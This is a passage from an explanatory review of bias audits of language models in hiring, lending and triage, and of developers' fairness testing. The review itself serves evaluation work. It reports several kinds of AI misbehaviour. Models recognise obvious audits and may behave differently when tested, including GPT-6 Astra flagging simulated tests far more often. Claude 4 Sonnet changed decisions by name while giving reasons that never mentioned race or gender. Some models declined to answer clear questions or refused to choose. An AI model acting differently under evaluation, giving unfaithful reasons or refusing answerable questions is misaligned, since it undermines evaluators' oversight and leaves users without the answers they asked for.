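Some of the added reasons had no basis in the application. Mistral-7B cited collateral more often for minority areas, although the ratio of the loan to the home's value was the same in both versions. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model trained further on financial text, more often cited the applicant's credit history, which the prompt did not mention.

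Telling the models to be fair and obey the law on equal credit made the use of "Other" more unequal. "Other" was significantly more common for minority areas in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group without the instruction, and in 35 with it. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer reasons in total for denying applications from Black neighbourhoods in Illinois than for denying their white-area versions (4.39 against 5.21), but it used "Other" in 68.1% of the minority-area denials and 41.7% of the white-area ones. Counting reasons alone would have made the minority-area applicants appear better off.

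The prompts stated the share of minority residents in each neighbourhood but left out credit scores and savings, which real underwriters use. Without these, the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. A lender could also delete the share of minority residents from the prompt, although a postcode might still act as a proxy for it. Agarwal and colleagues did not test larger models, which lenders are more likely to use. They also used the same prompt format for all four models, and at least three of them were not trained on it. The results are good evidence that decisions and reasons can diverge, but weak evidence about how often they do so at real lenders.

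### What a test should record

A tester who keeps only the final decisions cannot detect most of these effects. A fuller record would include:

- the people who enter and leave each stage, with their scores before any cutoff;
- the full text of summaries and assessments, so that the tester can apply new measures later;
- every request for more information and what the person had to do to meet it;
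- each reason for a refusal, listed separately;
- the model version, settings, prompts and any earlier conversation;
- the results of repeated runs on identical input;
- every test that the developer ran, including those it chose not to report.

The tester should also keep the matched versions of each case together, because if a system raises one Black applicant's score by 2 points and lowers another's by 2, the changes cancel out in the group average.

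To find out which stage causes a gap, the tester can hide the name from one stage at a time. For a summariser and a manager, there are four possible arrangements:

| Summariser sees the name | Manager sees the name | What can cause a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Summaries, manager or chance |
| No | Yes | Manager or chance |
| Yes | No | Summaries or chance |
| No | No | Chance alone |

The gaps of 5.2 and 2.0 points that Zollo and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B belong to the first two rows. The third row would measure the effect of the summaries more directly, provided that the tester also removed pronouns and other clues. In the last row, all four versions of a CV are identical, so any gap shows how much the results vary by chance. Testing all four arrangements with 250 CVs takes 4,000 simulated decisions, which a developer can easily run. Using human managers would cost far more,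 and each manager could read only one version of a CV without noticing the repetition.

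## How context and question format change the result of an audit

Name-swap audits of similar decisions often disagree. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of language models, most of them about hiring. Two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two found some of each. Differences between models cannot fully explain this, because audits of the same model, GPT-3.5, also reached different conclusions.

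Audit results sometimes differ because the auditors asked different questions. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, identical CVs under men's and women's names. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire the women, yet most models recommended paying women less. The pay gap across all industries was under 3 cents in the dollar. The direction of the reported bias would therefore have depended on whether an auditor asked only about hiring or only about pay.

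### Adding company details to a hiring prompt

The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the question. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave each of 111 IT workers' CVs names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, then asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The results below are averages over the four instructions.

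When Karvonen and Marks used a bare prompt, four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap was 12 points.

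All of these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. The models' written reasons did not help detect the problem. In 63 cases Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed, and it never mentioned race or gender in its reasons.

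Part of the increase may come from the lower acceptance rate. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the bare prompt, which left little room for a gap, and 40% with the realistic one. If the names had shifted the log odds of an interview by the same amount with both prompts, a gap of 2 points at 87% would have become about 4 points at 40%. The observed gap was 11 points, so the added context probably did more than bring candidates closer to the cutoff.

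### Editing the model's internal signals

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal calculations instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. The edit works as follows for race, and in the same way for gender:

1. Run the model on invented decisions that differ in the person's race, using the dataset from Tamkin and colleagues' 70-decision study. Average the activations for the Black versions and for the white versions. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction **u** that tracks race.
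2. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along **u**.
3. When the model is in use, move every activation **v** to that midpoint:

**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − b)**u**.

Suppose the average position along **u** is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so b = 2. Activations at 2.7 and 0.9 both move to 2. The parts of each activation unrelated to **u** stay the same.

The edit reduced the gaps in the four open-weight models to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them. It may carry over to new uses better than an instruction does, because an instruction's effect depends on the rest of the prompt, which differs in every use, while the edit acts on a signal that the model seems to represent in much the same way whatever the prompt. Karvonen and Marks used invented paragraphs that stated people's race and gender or implied them through names to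 find the directions, but the edit also worked on real CVs and with details from General Motors. It also worked on CVs without names, where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college or a mostly white one.

But all of these tests concerned hiring, so the edit is still unproven for loans or medical triage. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt at a similar edit that removed only about half the bias and did not transfer well between prompts. Deployers who can access a model only through the developer's servers cannot make the edit. The developer could not leave it on for every customer, because some uses, such as medical advice, need information about sex.

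The edit also had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot explain the whole 13.5-point rise. If half the candidates are disfavoured, raising their acceptance rate to match the other half's increases the overall rate by only half the gap. Closing 12-point gaps for both race and gender would therefore add at most 12 points. An employer who used the edit would need to recheck its cutoff.

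### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk proposed that the format of the question explains much of the disagreement between audits. The benchmark FairFund-Bench consists of 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, under names that suggest a sex and one of four races. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several people.

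When the models rated claimants, they slightly favoured minorities. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the same models ranked claimants, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than white claimants. They placed Hispanic claimants 0.044 positions lower, but the 95% interval just includes zero. There was no effect for Black claimants. The claim that rating and ranking give opposite results is therefore well supported only for Asian claimants, and both effects are tiny.

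The contrast was greater when models divided money. In "transparent" comparisons, the requests were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In "disguised" comparisons, the requests described different situations, and each race appeared with each situation equally often across the whole test. The typical model divided the money equally in only 2% of the disguised comparisons designed to test race. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121.

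Some of that rise could be random variation, which does not cancel out in an average of absolute gaps like the $121. Equal division removes this variation along with any bias. For comparison, people whose need came from a problem such as alcoholism received $795 more if they said they were in treatment.

### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They took 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency triage from AgentFairBench and paired each profile with 40 names. Five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) answered 40,726 requests in total.

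The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed. In the main ranking test, which was disguised, the four applications in a group differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. Before collecting data, Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main question, which was whether the difference between Black and white job applicants would reverse when the models ranked applications instead of rating them.

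The audit's 36 planned comparisons covered Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white applicants, and women against men, each in three domains and three formats. No effect was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Some small effects may still be real. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white ones, about half the difference in FairFund-Bench, and Black borrowers scored 0.045 points higher than white ones. On its own, the lending result would have a p-value of roughly 0.003, but under the correction, the strongest of the 36 results needs a p-value of about 0.0014 or lower. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white ones, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often.

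Vohra and Ravikiran also ran the original charity requests on their five models. The estimates were in the same direction as Lukk's for both rating and ranking, but both intervals included zero. This is weak evidence that some unidentified feature of the charity materials produces the reversal.

### How much the null result rules out

A test that finds nothing may simply be too weak. One way to check is to plant a disparity of known size in the data and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings:

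| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |

The analysis can therefore detect a large disparity, but in the disputed range of 0.10 and below, it could not distinguish the planted disparity from zero.

Equivalence tests give stronger evidence that an effect is small. An ordinary test checks whether the data rule out an effect of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out an effect as large as a margin the researcher set in advance. The researcher calculates a 90% interval for the effect, and if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the true effect is probably smaller than the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's results as margins, 0.090 points for rating and 0.067 positions for ranking.

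Their ratings passed in all three domains. The first hiring rankings did not, because the interval extended to 0.174 positions, beyond the margin. After they added 600 groups of four to the original 150, the interval extended only to 0.052, which is within the margin. They did not collect more rankings for lending or triage, where the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a ranking penalty of 0.067 could go undetected in either domain.

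The penalty in FairFund-Bench applied to Asian claimants, but the enlarged hiring test compared Black and white applicants. The test therefore shows that Black applicants do not face a penalty of that size in this set-up, but not whether Asian applicants do. Vohra and Ravikiran also disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result.

### List position and recognisable tests

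In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first came out 0.11 positions higher than the same candidate would have elsewhere in the list. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference is not statistically significant, so list position mattered about as much as any demographic detail, and possibly more. Favoring the first candidate is not discrimination in itself, but it becomes a problem if the order is related to a protected attribute, for example when an employer lists applicants by surname. A deployer can avoid this by shuffling the list.

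Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had answered and asked what the request was for. When the four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so for 2% of disguised comparisons. When given multiple-choice answers, however, the models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised comparisons and for 74% of similar ones with no racial difference. Including "fairness test" as an option apparently led the models to choose it, so multiple-choice questions can greatly exaggerate how often models recognise an audit.

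Models may treat everyone equally in obvious tests for reasons other than recognizing the test. Lukk argued that the equal division of money was specific to race and gender, because models rarely divided it equally when otherwise identical requests gave different causes of need. But the cause of need is relevant to who should get help. When Vohra and Ravikiran varied an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, the models tied the four applications every time, as they did for race. The models also described these hobby comparisons as fairness tests 89% of the time, so the experiment cannot show whether they tied the applications because they recognized a test or because the applications were equally good. In either case, a test with identical applications provides little information about how a model will treat applicants who differ.

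Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false reversal. When they reworded the rating instruction, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white ones. This happened because a flaw in how they assigned names for this part of the study had put Black names on weaker applications more often. When they compared only comparable applications, the effect of the wording was 0.01 points.

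### Which model looks more biased

Changing the question format can also change how models rank. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) turned each of 200 statements about stereotypes into four types of task, modelled on existing benchmarks such as BBQ. They tested eight models, and in 9 of the 28 possible pairs, the model that looked more biased on one type of task looked less biased on another. Some of these 9 pairs were nearly tied, but in 5 the difference was statistically clear in both directions.

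Changing only the wording had less effect. With three equivalent versions of a question, the models changed their answer to 10.5% of the statements on average. They also changed 6.3% of their answers when asked an identical question three times, so more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording was ordinary variation between repeated answers.

Gan and colleagues also compared ways of spending 200 questions per model, measuring how far each result was from the average over all 360 question templates that gave a comparable answer. Using one template for all 200 questions gave an average error of 10.6 percentage points. Spreading the questions at random over the templates and statements cut the error to 1.9 points. A developer who does not know how customers will phrase their requests can do the same without asking more questions. But the researchers chose the templates themselves, and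 the test measures agreement with stereotypes rather than decisions such as rejecting an applicant.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten models and found even less agreement between the tests. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. For gender it was 0.07, no better than chance, although with so few models they could have missed weak agreement. The direction of bias also depended on the question format. Models usually picked the woman when they had to choose between two equal candidates, but followed stereotypes when they described people in various occupations. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between a man and a woman. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, because counting them as unbiased answers would reward a model for not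 answering.

### Cues other than names

Audits also differ in how they signal who a person is. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and reports that conclusions about bias depend on which cue the tester uses. No single cue is always the most revealing. Earlier research had found that models treated a group more favorably when the prompt named it than when dialect implied it. But *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports more bias when the prompt described someone as a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect.

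A CV without a name can still reveal a candidate's ethnicity and sex. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight groups. Models could identify a candidate's ethnicity and sex almost perfectly from these details. Languages revealed ethnicity, and activities and hobbies indicated sex.

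The 18 models in this study tended to favour Chinese and Caucasian men. When they scored each CV separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, and Malay women came last. When they compared each CV with a version that had no personal details, Indian candidates did worst, and Malay and Indian women ranked above Malay and Indian men. Asking the models for reasons slightly increased the average gap between the best and worst groups, but the effect varied by model and was not statistically significant.

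These results seem to contradict the preference for women that Karvonen and Marks found, but the cues carry different information. A name reveals almost nothing about ability, whereas an employer could reasonably infer useful skills from membership in a robotics club. Tan and colleagues doubt that this difference fully explains the results, because the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. In a separate check on four models, the CVs differed only in the stated language, and the version that listed Chinese still did best.

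Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, measured how much gendered wording in a CV changes a model's salary estimate. They gave five mostly older models matched versions of 2,484 CVs. The women's and men's versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Estimates for men were 1.0% to 2.8% higher in all ten combinations of model and assigned role (an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert).

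In another experiment, with 300 CVs and four of the models, Keita and colleagues varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. Changing only the names would therefore have missed much of the difference, while changing everything at once would not have shown how much of it was a response to sex.

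### Older and newer models

Audits disagree partly because the models have changed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applicants, identical except for race or gender, for about 6,000 real job advertisements. The race test used 24,024 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants, and men 1.9 points more often than women.

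None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. This fits the idea that developers overcorrected when they tried to remove bias, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the study from before 2024, so the evidence of a change between generations depends on that one model.

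Newer models are not always more neutral. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender, but GLM-5.1, released a month later, favoured Black applicants by 1.6 points.

### Whether the 2025 and 2026 results conflict

The studies gave different models different information and asked them different questions:

| Study | Cue | Question and context | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
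| Karvonen and Marks | Name, pronouns | Interview or not, with company details | Favours Black and female candidates by up to 12 points |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Phone screen or not, for real job advertisements | Most later models favour Black applicants by up to 3.0 points, women by up to 5.8 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rate, decide or rank, with a minimal prompt | No effect survives correction |
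| Tan and colleagues | Languages, hobbies | Score or compare CVs without names | Favours Chinese and Caucasian men |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns, descriptions | Estimate a salary | Favours men by 1.0% to 2.8% |

Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points, while Vohra and Ravikiran found almost none. These results seem to conflict more than any others, but Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps with a bare prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran's 2026 study did not test prompts that include a company's culture and a limit on places. Its ratings for hiring and lending showed hints of an effect, which also favoured Black applicants.

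The choice of profiles may explain the difference. Sample size does not, since Vohra and Ravikiran could have reliably detected a gap of half a percentage point in yes-or-no hiring decisions. Such precision from only 600 decisions for each race suggests that the answer for a given profile hardly ever changed with the name. Few of the 12 profiles can therefore have been borderline, and a small preference changes a decision only in borderline cases. Karvonen and Marks used 111 CVs and, in some tests, a strict limit on places. When Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that limit, they relaxed it until the model accepted 39%, and a gap of 10 to 11 percentage points appeared.

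The newer models may also be less biased, and names alone may be a weaker cue than names with pronouns. None of these studies separates the explanations, because none ran both kinds of prompt on the same recent models. Running both kinds on five models, with the 111 CVs in four versions each and four anti-bias instructions, would take 17,760 decisions, less than half the number of requests that Vohra and Ravikiran made.

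## What developers test and how they try to foresee uses

An employer who wants to know whether a language model treats applicants fairly may first look for the developer's test results. Developers publish these in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported quite different tests of demographic bias, and neither company's bias section covered hiring decisions.

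### BBQ

Anthropic relies on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues built by hand in 2021. Each item is a short passage about two people who differ in an attribute such as age, race, gender, disability or socioeconomic status, followed by a question about them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, gives an example. The new members of a book club meet its two organisers, one aged 78 and the other 22. The model must say who was forgetful. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown", and a model that picks the 78-year-old is probably relying on a stereotype. A clear version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the correct answer.

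Each version yields an accuracy and a bias score. In Parrish and colleagues' original formula, the bias score for clear questions is

s = 2 × n_stereotyped / n_named − 1,

where n_named counts the answers that name one of the two people and n_stereotyped counts those that fit the stereotype. The correct answer fits the stereotype in about half of the clear questions, so a model that gets everything right scores 0. For ambiguous questions, the formula multiplies s by the share of wrong answers. A model that almost never guesses therefore scores close to 0, however one-sided its few guesses are.

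The table shows Anthropic's results from September 2026, plus those for an older model from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which came out in June. Anthropic changed its testing software in between, but this moved the scores of the models in both cards by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, clear | Bias, clear | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
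| Mythos 5.1 | 89.9% | −0.91% | 100% | 0.03% |
| Opus 5 | 82.1% | −2.00% | 100% | 0.02% |
| Mythos 5 | 84.1% | −1.84% | 99.9% | 0.10% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 1.77% | 98.6% | 0.55% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (June) | 88.1% | −0.67% | 97.5% | 1.41% |

Recent Claude models show hardly any bias by these scores, partly because they rarely guess. If Anthropic used the original formula, the models still lean towards stereotypes when they do guess: about 70% of Sonnet 5's wrong answers to ambiguous questions fitted the stereotype, as did about 78% of Sonnet 4.6's. The ambiguous questions are also now so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models.

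Sonnet 5 also did much worse than Sonnet 4.6 on the clear questions. Anthropic attributes almost all of the drop to the newer model choosing "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer. For example, in one passage an elderly man was helping a younger man who was struggling to recall an event. Asked who had trouble remembering, Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely to choose "cannot be determined" than when the elderly man was the one struggling.

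The bias score largely does not reflect failures to answer clear questions. Suppose a model gets 200 clear questions, and the correct answer fits the stereotype in 100 of them. If the model declines to answer 28 questions in each half and gets the rest right, its accuracy is 72% and its bias score is exactly 0. A law firm that used the model to work out from witness statements who did what would get no answer more than a quarter of the time.

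When the failures are uneven, the score makes the difference look small. If all of Sonnet 5's errors on clear questions were failures to choose, its score of 1.77% would mean it got about 74% right when the answer fitted a stereotype and 71% when it contradicted one.

Anthropic ran BBQ without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer adds to every conversation. These instructions can greatly change how a model responds. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the September model responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with Claude.ai's. A deployer's own instructions might make demographic bias better or worse, and the BBQ results cannot show which. The correlation studies also found that general scores do not reliably predict bias in particular tasks.

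### Fairness towards the user

OpenAI instead checks whether a chatbot's answers depend on the user's name. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes conversations built from more than 600 requests. The user first gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then asks for something, such as a fairytale. GPT-4o rates whether the differences between the answers reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI calls this first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot.

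The test comes from a much larger 2024 OpenAI study of real ChatGPT conversations. The study covered six models and millions of interactions, with 66 tasks in nine domains and names that suggested two genders and four races. A language model compared the answers, which let the researchers study private conversations without reading them all. Human raters independently checked the model's judgements.

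The researchers found no difference in overall answer quality between groups. A harmful stereotype appeared in about one answer in 1,000 on average, and in about one in 100 in the worst cases. Open-ended requests, such as writing a story, produced more stereotypes than other requests. The later stages of training, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers, had reduced the problem considerably.

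The human raters agreed with the language model less often about race than about gender, so the results for race are less certain. Names also reveal little about disability and give only a rough idea of age.

The test in the system cards is narrower than the original study because it compares only male and female names. Its score estimates how much more often the model would give a biased answer to one group of names than to the other in normal use. GPT-5.1 scored 0.0128, GPT-5.2 0.0100, GPT-5.4 0.0088 and GPT-5.5 0.0112. OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 level with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two, so the test shows no steady progress or decline.

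These scores depend on an assumption about how hard the test is. OpenAI chose requests that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. It estimates that they are about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten. GPT-5.5's result before this division was about 0.112. If the requests were only five times as difficult for GPT-5.5, its score should be about 0.022, twice the published figure. The test could also miss new problems, because it leaves out requests that produced no bias in GPT-4o-mini, even if they would bring out a stereotype in GPT-5.5.

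The bias section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains only this test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no main section on bias.

OpenAI also tests for hateful content. On difficult requests involving hate or harassment, the three versions of GPT-5.6 gave acceptable answers at least 98% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5.1. The test counts violations of OpenAI's policy, so a model could pass and still treat job applicants unequally in polite language.

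### Decisions that the cards leave out

The other two parts of Anthropic's bias section cover political even-handedness and election integrity. The political test is much more varied than BBQ, with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing points of view, on 150 topics and in nine types of task, including persuasive writing and humorous stories. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The same approach could work for race, sex or disability, but the section has no such test.

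The model does not have to shortlist job applicants, approve loans, choose tenants, admit students or decide which patients to see first in any of the three parts. OpenAI's test does not cover these decisions either, because it covers only how ChatGPT treats the user. It could detect ChatGPT giving a woman worse help with her own CV, but not ChatGPT rating her lower when a recruiter pastes in the same CV.

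Developers almost certainly foresaw these uses. Anthropic's researchers tested 70 hypothetical decisions in 2023, including job offers and mortgages. The company's usage policy sets requirements for high-risk uses, and the September card reports how well the model performs in legal work, office work and healthcare. Both companies may run unpublished fairness tests, but deployers cannot use those results to choose a model.

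### What people use chatbots for

Usage records show how closely these tests match everyday use. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of more than a million conversations with automatic classifiers. Nearly 80% fell into three categories: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. Writing was the most common use at work, and in about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change an existing text, for example by editing or translating it.

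*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched more than four million Claude conversations to a US database of occupational tasks. Software development and writing together made up nearly half of usage.

OpenAI's test resembles these conversations more than BBQ does, since few people ask a chatbot BBQ-style questions such as which of two strangers was forgetful. But discrimination may do more harm in less common uses. Broad categories can also hide decisions about people. If a manager pastes in ten CVs and asks which applicants to interview, a classifier might record this as seeking advice or analysing information.

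A rare use can still affect many people. In July 2025, ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week. If one message in 100,000 asked for a decision about a job applicant, there would be 180,000 such requests a week. A random sample of a million messages would contain about ten of them, which might be enough for a developer to notice the use but far too few to measure bias in it.

Records also have to protect users' privacy. Anthropic's system for analysing conversations leaves out groups of conversations so small that they might identify someone, so the published records are least informative about unusual uses.

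### Testing on real conversations

OpenAI already has a method that could test fairness in the uses people actually make of ChatGPT. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions, the company estimated how often the model would break its content rules. As OpenAI describes it, the method works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data.
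2. Remove the older model's last answer and have the new model write its own.
3. Have an automatic system label any answer that breaks a rule.

The forecast for harassment, for example, was 8.6 violations per 100,000 answers. OpenAI checked the method by using it to reproduce the results of GPT-5.5, which was already in use. The simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2.

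To measure fairness, a developer would need to have a new model answer each conversation as written, then at least once more with the sex or race of someone in it changed. The model should also answer the original a second time, to show how much its answers vary by chance. OpenAI's 2024 study varied users' names in a similar way. Varying details about the people users mention would extend the test to applicants, tenants and patients.

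A random sample would contain few such people, so OpenAI could use a classifier to find conversations about them and test all the conversations it finds. The classifier might miss unusual conversations.

Using real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI found that in the simulated conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely reasoned about how it would be graded, but it did so far more often in some artificial tests. That advantage may shrink as models improve. In a similar simulation using OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of recognising the test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations.

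### Uses that the developer cannot see

OpenAI's simulation for GPT-5.6 used only ChatGPT conversations. A company that builds a model into its own hiring software usually connects to the model directly, so its requests do not appear in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model's developer may know the company's name but not what the software decides or who is affected.

*Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examines AI that companies sell as a ready-made service, such as software that analyses faces or text. It classifies these services by how much control they leave to the customer. Its central argument is that fairness depends on context, while the provider sells much the same product to everyone. The paper is a market analysis, not a survey, so it cannot show how often selling similar products for different contexts leads to discrimination.

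Suppose a company sells a service that scores text as positive or negative, and tests it on product reviews from different groups of customers. A shop can use it to find unhappy customers. A recruiter might use the same service to score written interview answers, where a gap in scores between native and non-native speakers could keep people from being hired. The company has never seen these answers, and the recruiter may have no way to retrain the service. If each assumes the other has checked for bias, the service will go unchecked for this use.

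For general-purpose models, Raman and colleagues want companies to disclose where a system's parts come from and the context it is meant for, and to test how its behaviour changes with different inputs and design choices. They avoid setting a fixed standard for fair outcomes, such as the four-fifths rule. For BBQ, this approach might mean publishing results with several system prompts. A recruiter could then at least see whether instructions like its own change the results.

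Developers can disclose information without learning how each customer uses the system, which customers may want to keep secret. But disclosure helps only deployers who have the time and skill to act on it.

### Uses that nobody thinks of

Developers miss some uses because nobody imagines them. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) argue in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that fairness research keeps returning to a small set of familiar harms and overlooks how different people might use a system or be affected by it, including people who never use it. They recommend thinking about harm in context, with a wider range of people and uses in mind. Like Lewicki and colleagues, they make an argument but do not count missed harms.

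Researchers have built tools to help developers foresee harms. One of them, AHA! by Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), starts from a description of a planned system. It combines ways the system might go wrong, such as wrongly flagging someone, with the people who might be affected, and turns each combination into a short story with the harm left blank. Crowd workers and a language model then fill in the blank.

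The team collected 4,113 possible harms for five planned systems. The crowd workers and the model together produced more varied harms than either alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI said the tool showed them harms they would not have thought of, but some worried that it replaces imagining harms with reviewing them. Reading the average of 823 harms per system would take almost 14 hours at one minute each.

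Farsight, a tool by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), shows people news reports of related AI failures while they write a prompt for a new application. It also suggests uses, affected people and harms, all of which they can edit. In a study of 42 people who prototype such applications, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight.

ExploreGen, by Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024), generates possible uses of a technology and classifies their risk under the EU's AI Act. The team tested it on face recognition with 25 practitioners, who considered the uses realistic, found many of them new, and judged 94.5% of the risk classifications correct.

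These evaluations show that the tools produce plausible ideas and that people find them helpful, but not whether the tools predict what people will do with a system. Researchers could test this by giving a tool a description of ChatGPT as it was in 2022 and counting how many of the uses in the 2025 records the tool lists. The tool's language model would have to predate those uses, since otherwise it could repeat them from its training data.

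Developers who list possible uses also have to test them. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a method that does both. A language model writes questions that mention a person's sex, race or another attribute, and a second model judges the chatbot's answers. A question gets a high score only if the answer is biased, the user did not ask for the bias, the chatbot did not refuse, and the attribute is irrelevant to the question. The method then rewrites the highest-scoring questions and tries new subjects to find where bias is most likely.

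Parental care was one such subject when the attribute was sex. The method can also replace the stated attribute with a hint, such as a first name, which is closer to how people write to a chatbot. A developer could use it to find problems in subjects its team had not suggested. But because the method searches for bad answers, its results cannot show how common bias is in ordinary use. The results also depend on the second model's judgement.

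### Missing data about people

To check a deployed system's real decisions for fairness, a developer or deployer needs to know which group each person belongs to. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who work on or near algorithmic fairness, mostly in companies. Some had no access to personal data, while others were legally required to collect it to check for discrimination. Many were unsure how to balance fairness against privacy, which categories to use, or whether a company should guess a person's race.

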